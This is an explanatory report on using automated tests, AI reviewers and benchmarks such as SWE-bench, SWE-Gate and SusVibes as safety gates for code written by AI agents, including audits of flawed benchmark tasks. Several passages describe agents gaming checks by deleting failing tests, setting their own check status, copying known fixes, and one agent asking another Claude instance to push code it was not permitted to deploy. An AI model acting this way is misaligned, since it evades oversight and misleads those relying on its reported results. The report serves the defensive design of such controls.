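# Automated evaluation of code written by AI agents, and its use as a safety control

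## What is evaluated, where the checks run, and what makes a check a safety control

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Automated evaluation uses software, including other AI models, to judge whether the agent and its code are good enough to use. Programmers have long tested code automatically, but they have also read one another's changes before accepting them, and agents now write more code than people can read. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, reports that Anthropic's Claude models write about 80% of the code that joins its codebase. It also reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

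Other companies are also short of review capacity. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its own AI reviewer performs more than one in five code reviews on its site. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, concludes that where nobody reads every change, automatic constraints have to decide what goes through. If one of these constraints wrongly accepts a harmful change, users may be the first to notice.

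### One change, from request to users

In a worked example from Anthropic's teaching material for software teams, an insurer runs a website where customers check the status of their claims. Its on-call engineers want a log of which claim a customer asked for and what the system returned. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* follows the same website through to release.

An engineer gives the request to a coding agent. The agent reads the code and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It includes a rule against logging the full content of requests and responses, because they can hold personal data. The agent edits the program and runs the tests, short programs that run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

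The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that people and programs can inspect before it joins the main codebase. This triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Often a test fails, a reviewer leaves comments, or the change conflicts with someone else's. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles these problems too.

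Once the required checks have passed and the required people have approved, someone merges the change into the main codebase. In the insurer's delivery pipeline (the sequence of steps between author and user), the change then goes through a staged release, which moves it through separate environments in turn. The merge triggers a release to staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. An agent releases the new version there, waits five minutes and checks the server error rate for each part of the site. If the rate for any part is above 1% of requests, the agent rolls back to the previous version. For production, the system customers use, the agent only prepares the release, and a named release manager has to authorise it.

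### Evaluating the agent and evaluating the change

A change-level check tests one particular change, for example by checking whether new logging code passes the tests and whether it leaks anything. An agent-level eval measures how often the agent that wrote the code produces acceptable work on similar tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an eval as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. The eval measures the model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions, so a team needs to rerun it whenever either changes.

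The insurer's team turns the finished logging change into an eval. It restores the code as it stood before the change, gives the agent the original request again and applies five checks to the result. The tests must pass, the code must meet the style rules, and no line may have been removed from the existing tests. No field tagged as personal data may reach the logs, nor may any response body. Anthropic recommends collecting 20 to 50 such tasks from recent work and running them on a schedule and after every edit to the agent's instructions. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench apply the same method to bugs from open-source projects.

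Agents vary from run to run, which makes it harder to use evals as a gate, a check that must pass before a change or release can proceed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time. The sample suite for the insurer still blocks an instruction change unless every eval passes, though Anthropic allows that a team may set a lower bar. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), Google's account of the same problem, advises against blocking pull requests on single runs, in favor of tracking pass rates over batches. jedi.be's *CI/CD for Context* recommends at least five trials per scenario and a failure rate agreed in advance. The arithmetic supports this advice. If each of 50 evals passes 99% of the time when nothing is wrong, and failures are independent, all 50 pass together only about 60% of the time, so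 the suite blocks about two in five harmless instruction changes.

A team needs both evals and change-level checks. A 95% pass rate on evals doesn't identify which of today's changes are in the other 5%. Change-level checks can stop bad changes one at a time while the cause, perhaps one reworded instruction, keeps producing more.

The checks themselves come in a handful of kinds:

- Tests run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.
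- Type checkers and linters read code without running it, and flag mismatched data (text where a number belongs) or error-prone patterns.
- Security scanners search the code, or probe a running copy of it, for known kinds of vulnerability.
- An LLM judge is a language model that scores or vetoes work against written criteria.
- An AI reviewer is a model that reads a pull request, usually with access to the whole codebase, and reports bugs.
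- Monitoring after release measures the live software, through error rates for example, and many teams also watch the revert rate, the share of merged changes that they later undo.

Many of these checks can run at several points. If a test fails while the agent is still working, the agent has to try again, while the same failure in CI delays the merge. Monitoring detects a fault only once it is in production.

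### When a check counts as a safety control

A team can run every check on that list and still have no safety control as engineers of hazardous plants understand the term. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its harmful end, regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* describes a tank where a low liquid level could send high pressure into downstream equipment and rupture it. A controller closes a valve when the level drops. A separate low-level alarm counts as an independent layer because it has its own connections and hardware, staff can inspect it, it is available at least 90% of the time, and it directly measures the condition that indicates the danger.

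To serve as a safety control, a check on code must target a named harm, have known error rates, be able to stop a change, be independent of the agent, be protected from editing by the agent, and behave in a defined way when it breaks.

The harm has to be specific because the same safeguard may count as a protection layer for one hazard and not for another, as the process-safety consultancy Primatech points out. For example, a type checker protects against some crashes but does not stop a customer's phone number from appearing in the logs.

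A check can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts a bad change, and a false block rejects a good one. Either can be common. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined the programs that validate AI-written code for graphics processors. In its main sample, they accepted between 120 and 233 of 268 faulty items and rejected at most 12 of 96 sound ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found the opposite pattern when they had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records they analysed, most of the false blocks came from checks that rejected every solution, which makes them useless even though they catch every invalid one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tried each model-written test suite on solutions already known to be correct and discarded the suites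 that rejected them. This simple remedy reduced false blocks from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, although far from all the suites passed the screening.

A check can stop a change only if it is configured to do so. On GitHub, a failed check doesn't block a merge until an administrator makes that check a requirement. AI reviewers also depend on configuration. Copilot now attaches a verdict to each review, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that its approval counts towards a merge only where an administrator has enabled this, which can be limited to certain files. Claude Ship, a set of agents from Anthropic, can approve routine changes under a policy that the team writes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic recommends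 that most customers first run the approving agent in observe-only mode, as Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) notes. This is sensible because teams can measure the agent's error rates before they rely on its approvals.

Independence is harder to establish. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share the same errors, and Yin and colleagues observed this. In one banking task, an agent wrote a check that listed the permitted operations but omitted a harmless query the task allowed. The solution it wrote to try out the check also omitted the query, so the trial could not expose the error, and the finished check rejected all nine valid solutions. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.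 Clinton describes a stronger arrangement at Anthropic, where several reviewing agents with narrow tasks and separate contexts examine each pull request, and claims that they do not share blind spots. Separate contexts do prevent one agent's misreading of a request from carrying over to the next, but Clinton offers no measurement of whether reviewers built on the same model overlook the same bugs.

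An agent that can edit its checks can pass them by weakening them, for example by deleting a failing test. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. Anthropic's sample suite guards against this by removing the eval files from the agent's working copy and grading from a copy made beforehand. Tests that the agent can run while it works are called visible tests, and those it can neither see nor run are called held-out tests. Reported results need protection too, because GitHub's *Status checks* states that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any check in it. An agent with that permission could in principle mark its own work as passed, but a team can require that the result come from a particular app. By default, GitHub also holds back CI on its agent's pull requests until a person approves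 the run, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to look for edits to the files that define the CI steps.

An agent can also get around its permissions by asking another agent to act for it. Clinton recounts that after a model upgrade, an incident-response agent at Anthropic, which could not deploy code, messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

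Checks also crash, time out or never start. A gate fails closed if the change then stays blocked, and fails open if the change goes through. GitHub does both. If a filter skips a whole CI workflow, its required checks stay pending and block the merge, but a single job skipped by a condition reports "Success". GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that a job which depends on a failed job is skipped and may not block merging. CircleCI, a company that runs CI for other firms, planned to report skipped jobs as successes but dropped the idea. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* gives the risk of bypassing required checks as a reason. Benchmarks have the same problem. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of coding agents, because its software counted skipped tests as passes. The insurer's production gate fails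 closed, because the release does not happen unless the program that looks for the release manager's authorisation runs.

### How many harmful changes get through

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 changes a day and 20 of them are harmful. A gate that catches 90% of the harmful changes stops 18 and lets 2 through. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of the 980 good changes, it holds up 49, so engineers see nearly three false alarms for every real catch and have a motive to start overriding the gate.

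At 10,000 changes a day, the same gate lets 20 harmful changes through and holds up 490 good ones. Its error rates haven't changed, but ten times as many harmful changes reach users. To get back to 2 a day, the company would need a gate that catches 99%, or a second gate that also catches 90%. The second gate achieves this only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both miss the same changes, 20 a day still get through.

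To show how well the gate works, a company needs to quote the share of harmful changes the gate misses, which is one in ten here. At the smaller volume, the gate accepts 933 changes, 931 of them good, so the company can truthfully report that 99.8% of what it merges is harmless. But that figure would have been 98% with no gate at all.

### What a pass leaves out

To measure a catch rate like the 90% in this example, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, collect examples, and count how many the gate stops. For any kind of harm missing from those examples, the catch rate is unknown and may be zero.

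Anthropic's logging example shows how this happens. Suppose a colleague shortens CLAUDE.md and drops the line about request and response bodies, which looks redundant because other tools already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. When the agent is given the task again, it logs the whole response. The tests pass, and so does the policy script that searches for tagged fields, because none of the three fields in the response is tagged. But one is a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number in the test data. Only the check for response bodies fails, and it exists because someone had already worried about them. Without that check, the suite would have had four checks, and all of them would have passed.

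A check covers only the behaviours its writers named and the inputs they sampled, so a pass is no evidence about the rest. The untested part can include the task itself. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, had three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder) write code for real commits. Manual inspection found code that passed every test without correctly implementing the fix or feature, in cases where the commit had added no test for it. A better model would make this mistake less often, but the same tests would still miss it.

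AI reviewers are somewhat less limited to failures that someone anticipated, because a model asked to look for any problem can report a bug nobody had in mind. It is hard to measure how often this happens, since any measurement needs a set of bugs that somebody already knows about. Monitoring and user complaints also reveal unforeseen failures, but only after those failures have reached someone. Anthropic advises teams to write a new eval after each production incident and keep it in the suite permanently, so the list of harms being checked for grows with each incident.

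## SWE-bench: how tests grade an agent's patch, and what audits and maintainers found

Most benchmarks for coding agents judge a patch (a set of edits to a program) by running tests on it. Researchers in automated program repair used the same method years before language models could write useful code. Their systems took a program with a known bug, generated many small edits, and kept any that made the whole test suite pass. GenProg, one of the best-known systems, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs this way.

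In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They concluded that GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 supposed fixes, the patched programs gave wrong output even on the existing tests. Some test scripts did not check the output at all, only that the program had exited without reporting an error.

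Other patches passed the tests properly but were still wrong, nearly always because they deleted functionality. Of 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. These deletions removed the symptom along with a feature that the tests barely covered. Some patches removed critical checks and created new security holes.

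Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how little a pass meant. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. When they added tests that exposed GenProg's bad patches and ran it again, it produced no patches. But they could write those tests only because they had already seen what the bad patches did. The original test suites had worked well enough for human programmers, perhaps because a person asked to fix a feature rarely deletes it.

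### How a past bug fix becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned the same kind of grading into a benchmark for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and made tasks from them in five steps:

1. Select a pull request that the project merged, that resolved a reported issue (usually a bug report or a feature request), and that changed the project's test files.
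2. Split it in two. The edits to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining edits become the "gold patch", the human solution.
3. Restore the code as it stood before the pull request. The text of the issue becomes the task description, without any comments from after work on the fix began, since those might give away the solution.
4. Run the hidden tests on the old code, apply the gold patch, and run them again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test. One that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test.
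5. Discard the task if it has no fail-to-pass test, or if the software does not install and run.

This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests or the gold patch. The grader then applies the agent's edits and runs the tests. The agent solves the task only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still passes. The fail-to-pass tests are meant to show that the agent resolved the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests that it broke nothing else. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

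In 60% of the tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has resolved the issue. The median task also has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. If an agent's patch breaks something that is tested only in other files, the grader does not detect it.

A programmer wrote the tests to check one existing solution, so they may depend on details of that solution and wrongly block a different but equally good one that lacks them. Like any tests, they also let through mistakes that their writer did not foresee.

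### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely reported scores on it when they released models. OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limits or from flaws in the benchmark.

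OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details of the original solution. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks, but this one got through.

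In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the issue described and still failed.

The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. An agent given only the issue and the code would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

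Some models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

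This was a good reason to stop using the scores to measure progress. But the audit is weak evidence of how often the tests accept bad code, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 tended to fail. o3 probably passed tasks whose tests were too weak to catch a wrong fix, so those tasks would have been left out of the sample.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose makers had tried to prevent these faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took public tasks only from projects whose licences they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code, and they bought private code from startups. People rewrote the issues, added requirements based on what the tests check, and named the functions and classes that the tests expect. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The tasks are also larger, with human solutions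 averaging 107 lines across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public.

On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark as well, and in July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and they marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that, overall, about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

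It sorted the flaws into four kinds, which differ in the error they cause:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions | False block |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that the agent could not reasonably have inferred | False block |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False block |
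| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes | False pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project with a misleading prompt. The prompt asks for one space in a piece of text where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

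Tests that reject correct patches make agents look worse than they are. Low-coverage tests, which can accept bad patches, are more worrying for anyone who uses tests as a gate, and the two reviews differed most on how common they are. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1% (about 30). Without those tasks, the engineers flagged 180 tasks and the AI-assisted review flagged 170. The reviews therefore roughly agreed on how many tasks have tests that reject correct patches, and most of the difference between their totals comes from low-coverage tests.

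Weak tests are probably harder to find than overly strict ones, because they produce passes instead of failed attempts that someone might investigate. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failures, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share of tasks with weak tests may well be higher than 9.4%.

An independent audit of the complete set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figures for the three flaws that cause false blocks total 23% to 25%, at the top of that range.

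The high scores also suggest a problem with the benchmark. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% means the agent passed 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those would have to be broken, about a tenth of the benchmark.

Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' figures, the agent passed at least 105 broken tasks, but only about 69 broken tasks had low test coverage as their main flaw. It therefore passed at least 36 tasks that it should have failed because of their tests or prompt. By the AI-assisted review's figures, there were at least 26 such passes. The agent may have guessed the project's conventions correctly, or it may have known the original fix. OpenAI had found some memorised material in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in Verified. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped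 the benchmark in June because some models copied the fix from the project's commit history, a case of reward hacking.

An agent that passes a broken task may still have fixed the problem properly and also happened to satisfy an unreasonable test. The score alone does not show whether the fix was proper, incomplete, or copied.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

Another way to judge the tests is to have maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, review the agents' code. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents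 ran on five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they could merge.

This blinding was worthwhile, because maintainers elsewhere often reject AI-written code for reasons unrelated to whether it works. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons open-source maintainers closed pull requests that they had labelled as low-quality AI output. These include incorrect fixes and failed builds, but also breaches of a project's AI policy and opposition to AI-generated code on principle. In most cases the maintainer gave no explanation.

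In METR's main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and METR counted all others as rejected. To check whether this was fair, METR also showed them 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found valid patches for only one issue. That is fewer than one might expect from OpenAI's audit, but the sample was small and not random.

Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR measured how often they reject code that is good enough. It resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without identifying them as such, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The test-based scores need no correction because every human patch passes the tests.

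After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test-based ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict about agents' patches as about human ones. This may not be quite true, since they could have recognised some of the old human patches and approved them with less scrutiny. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

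The reasons for rejection matter more to a safety argument than the size of the gap. Some patches failed only on code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the issue, or fixed it but broke something else, although they passed every test. Only these functional failures are false passes if the aim is to keep faulty software away from users. The 24-point gap includes both kinds, so it overstates how often buggy patches pass the tests. The reasons also varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests and more that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

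METR also expressed the gap in terms of the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes using the tests' grades and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgments. METR considers the exact figures unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

The study has several limits, most of which METR points out itself:

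- The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review.
- The maintainers had no CI, because the old versions of the code no longer supported it. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to mind if a patch added no tests of its own, which favoured the agents.
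- The newest model dates from late 2025, so the study does not show how large the gap is for current agents.
- Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, and one strict maintainer could account for much of that difference.

METR also found hints that the gap was widening by nearly 10 points a year, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

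### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around maintainers' judgement and tested newer models on it, citing METR's experiments as one reason. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists what an acceptable patch must do, and a patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These are weighted scores, not acceptance rates, so they can't be compared with METR's figures.

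To avoid false blocks, a language model adjusts the hidden tests to fit the names and wording in the agent's solution. To avoid false passes, each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries, with Devin's help, to get a wrong solution accepted, then fixes any weaknesses this exposes in the grading. The graders also apply the fail-to-pass idea to the agent's own tests by checking that they fail on the original, broken code. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did.

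Cognition reports that its benchmark has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, though it made that comparison itself. Trying to cheat each task is a real advance on tests written to confirm a single solution, but it finds only the wrong solutions that the task's author or Devin can think of.

A stricter standard is not always a safer one, as one of Cognition's examples shows. The task is to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, so users would notice nothing wrong today. The patch still fails, because if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new destination. A maintainer has good reason to object to that.

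Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version gives no credit to runs that looked up the solution online, and that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### When agents build on their own code

SWE-bench and FrontierCode start each task from a project's existing code and grade one change. An agent that works on a product for months has to build on what it wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then extends it to handle other programming languages, match code by structure, and fix what it finds. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have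 a lot to rewrite. The tests are hidden and check only the program's outward behaviour.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier steps, at 14.8% of the checkpoints. The figure rises to 28.1% without the carried-over tests, and to 66.8% with only the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly states or shows. So at more than half of the checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, it failed another test for the same checkpoint, on error handling or a less obvious case, and a suite with only core tests would have missed the failure.

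Orlanski and colleagues also measured the verbosity and erosion of the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. A function's "mass" is its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through it) multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and five functions that each have 25 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 0.67.

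That is about the average for the agents' code, 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects' histories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, repeating almost the same block of code for each of seven options. Agents' code also eroded about five times as fast per step, but this comparison is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit in a human project may change only a few lines.

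Whether erosion leads to faults is less clear. As the problems went on, the agents passed fewer core tests and cost more to run, but the later specifications may have been harder. A better test is to instruct agents to avoid bloated code. This reduced GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, yet the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, so cleaner code was not more correct, at least over the three to eight steps of these problems. With such instructions, the code generally started out cleaner but then got worse at much the same rate.

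Any harm from erosion may not appear until a person or an agent has to change a function that has become too tangled to follow. Tests on individual pull requests would not detect the erosion, because each change can pass while the code gets steadily worse. But a team could measure erosion and verbosity after every merge, since both can be calculated from the source code alone.

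## SWE-Gate and security benchmarks: patches that work and still break the rules

A patch can fix the reported bug and still break one of the project's rules, for example by changing an interface that other programs depend on. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for this reason. A program can check rules that are precise enough, so some benchmarks grade each patch with two sets of tests. The functional tests check whether the requested fix or feature works, and the second set checks whether the patch obeys a particular constraint, such as a compatibility rule or a security requirement.

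*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch a hidden failure if it passes the functional tests but breaks the constraint, because a team that ran only the functional tests would accept it. The hidden failure rate is the share of functionally successful patches that fail the constraint tests.

### From a review comment to a test

The constraints in SWE-Gate come from reviewers' comments on pull requests in established Python projects. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a data-validation library, changed a public format to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. A reviewer warned that the change would break existing code and suggested adding a new parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are gone, and another can check that code written for the old format still works.

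He and colleagues turned such comments into tasks in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the requests that reviewers stated explicitly. A filter discards those about formatting, naming or documentation, and those too vague to verify.
2. A language model keeps a request only if it adds something to the reported issue, and if a plausible patch could fix the issue while ignoring the request.
3. An agent transfers the constraint to a different project. It inserts a bug at a suitable place, describes the bug as a user would, and writes a functional test, a constraint test and two sample fixes.
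4. The tests run on four versions of the code, and the task survives only if the results match the table below.
5. A language model and then a person check what is left, for instance for constraints that merely repeat the issue.

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Not required |
| With the inserted bug | Fail | Not required |
| Bug fixed, constraint ignored | Pass | Fail |
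| Bug fixed, constraint obeyed | Pass | Pass |

One fix ignores the constraint and still passes the functional test, so the test does not enforce the constraint. The other fix satisfies both, which shows that they are compatible. The finished benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 projects.

In one task, a data-analysis library exports tables to the file format of Stata, a statistics program. The inserted bug makes the library silently accept unsupported data types. The functional test tries to export a column of complex numbers and passes if the library raises an error. The constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type, so the constraint test also looks for "complex128" in the message. The sample fix that ignores the constraint raises an error without naming the type. It passes the functional test, but a user with a large table would have to work out which column caused the problem.

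### How often working patches broke a stated rule

He and colleagues tested four models with the same agent software. In the main experiment, the agent received the issue and a written description of the constraint, but saw neither set of tests. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the constraint tests. GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, passed the functional tests on 227 tasks and both sets of tests on 160, a hidden failure rate of 29.5%.

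These agents had been told the rule. When He and colleagues left it out, which is closer to everyday work, the hidden failure rate rose to 49% (346 of 706 patches, calculated from the published rates). Stating the rule raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests from 360 to 423, but it also seems to have made the tasks harder, since fewer patches passed the functional tests. Each agent had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

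Some of the 221 failures may also be false blocks. He and colleagues tried to remove constraint tests that require more than the written constraint, but OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench show that screening can easily miss such tests.

GPT-5.5 did worst on constraints that required it to look beyond the failing line. Its working patches satisfied 82% of the constraints about telling a missing value from an empty one, but only 63% of those that required a fix to cover related cases, and about the same share of those about cleaning up resources such as open files.

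These rates do not apply to ordinary pull requests, because He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could break the constraint. Many of the violations are also minor, such as uninformative error messages, though a broken security rule can expose every user of the software.

### How a security test differs from a functional one

A functional test uses software as its users would and checks the result, while a security test tries an attack and checks that it fails. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives an example from the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. In certain assignments, the compiler stored an array's length before it had copied the data. Later safety checks passed when they should have failed, so a program could write outside the array. The fix puts two lines in the right order,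 but Haynes writes that every functional test in the project still passes when they are in the wrong order.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from changes that had fixed a vulnerability in a Python project and added tests for it. The added tests serve as security tests, and the project's existing tests serve as functional tests. One agent deletes the affected feature from the vulnerable version, and another writes a request for it that does not mention security. The vulnerable code must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code must pass both. The 186 tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness, with an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests per task. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, has 105 similar tasks in C and C++.

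One SusVibes task asks for the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Checking a password takes a noticeable amount of time, so when an account has no usable password, Django's own code runs a fake check that takes about as long. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately for these accounts. Its answer was correct, so the functional tests passed. But an attacker who times the responses can find out which usernames exist and target those people with phishing or stolen passwords.

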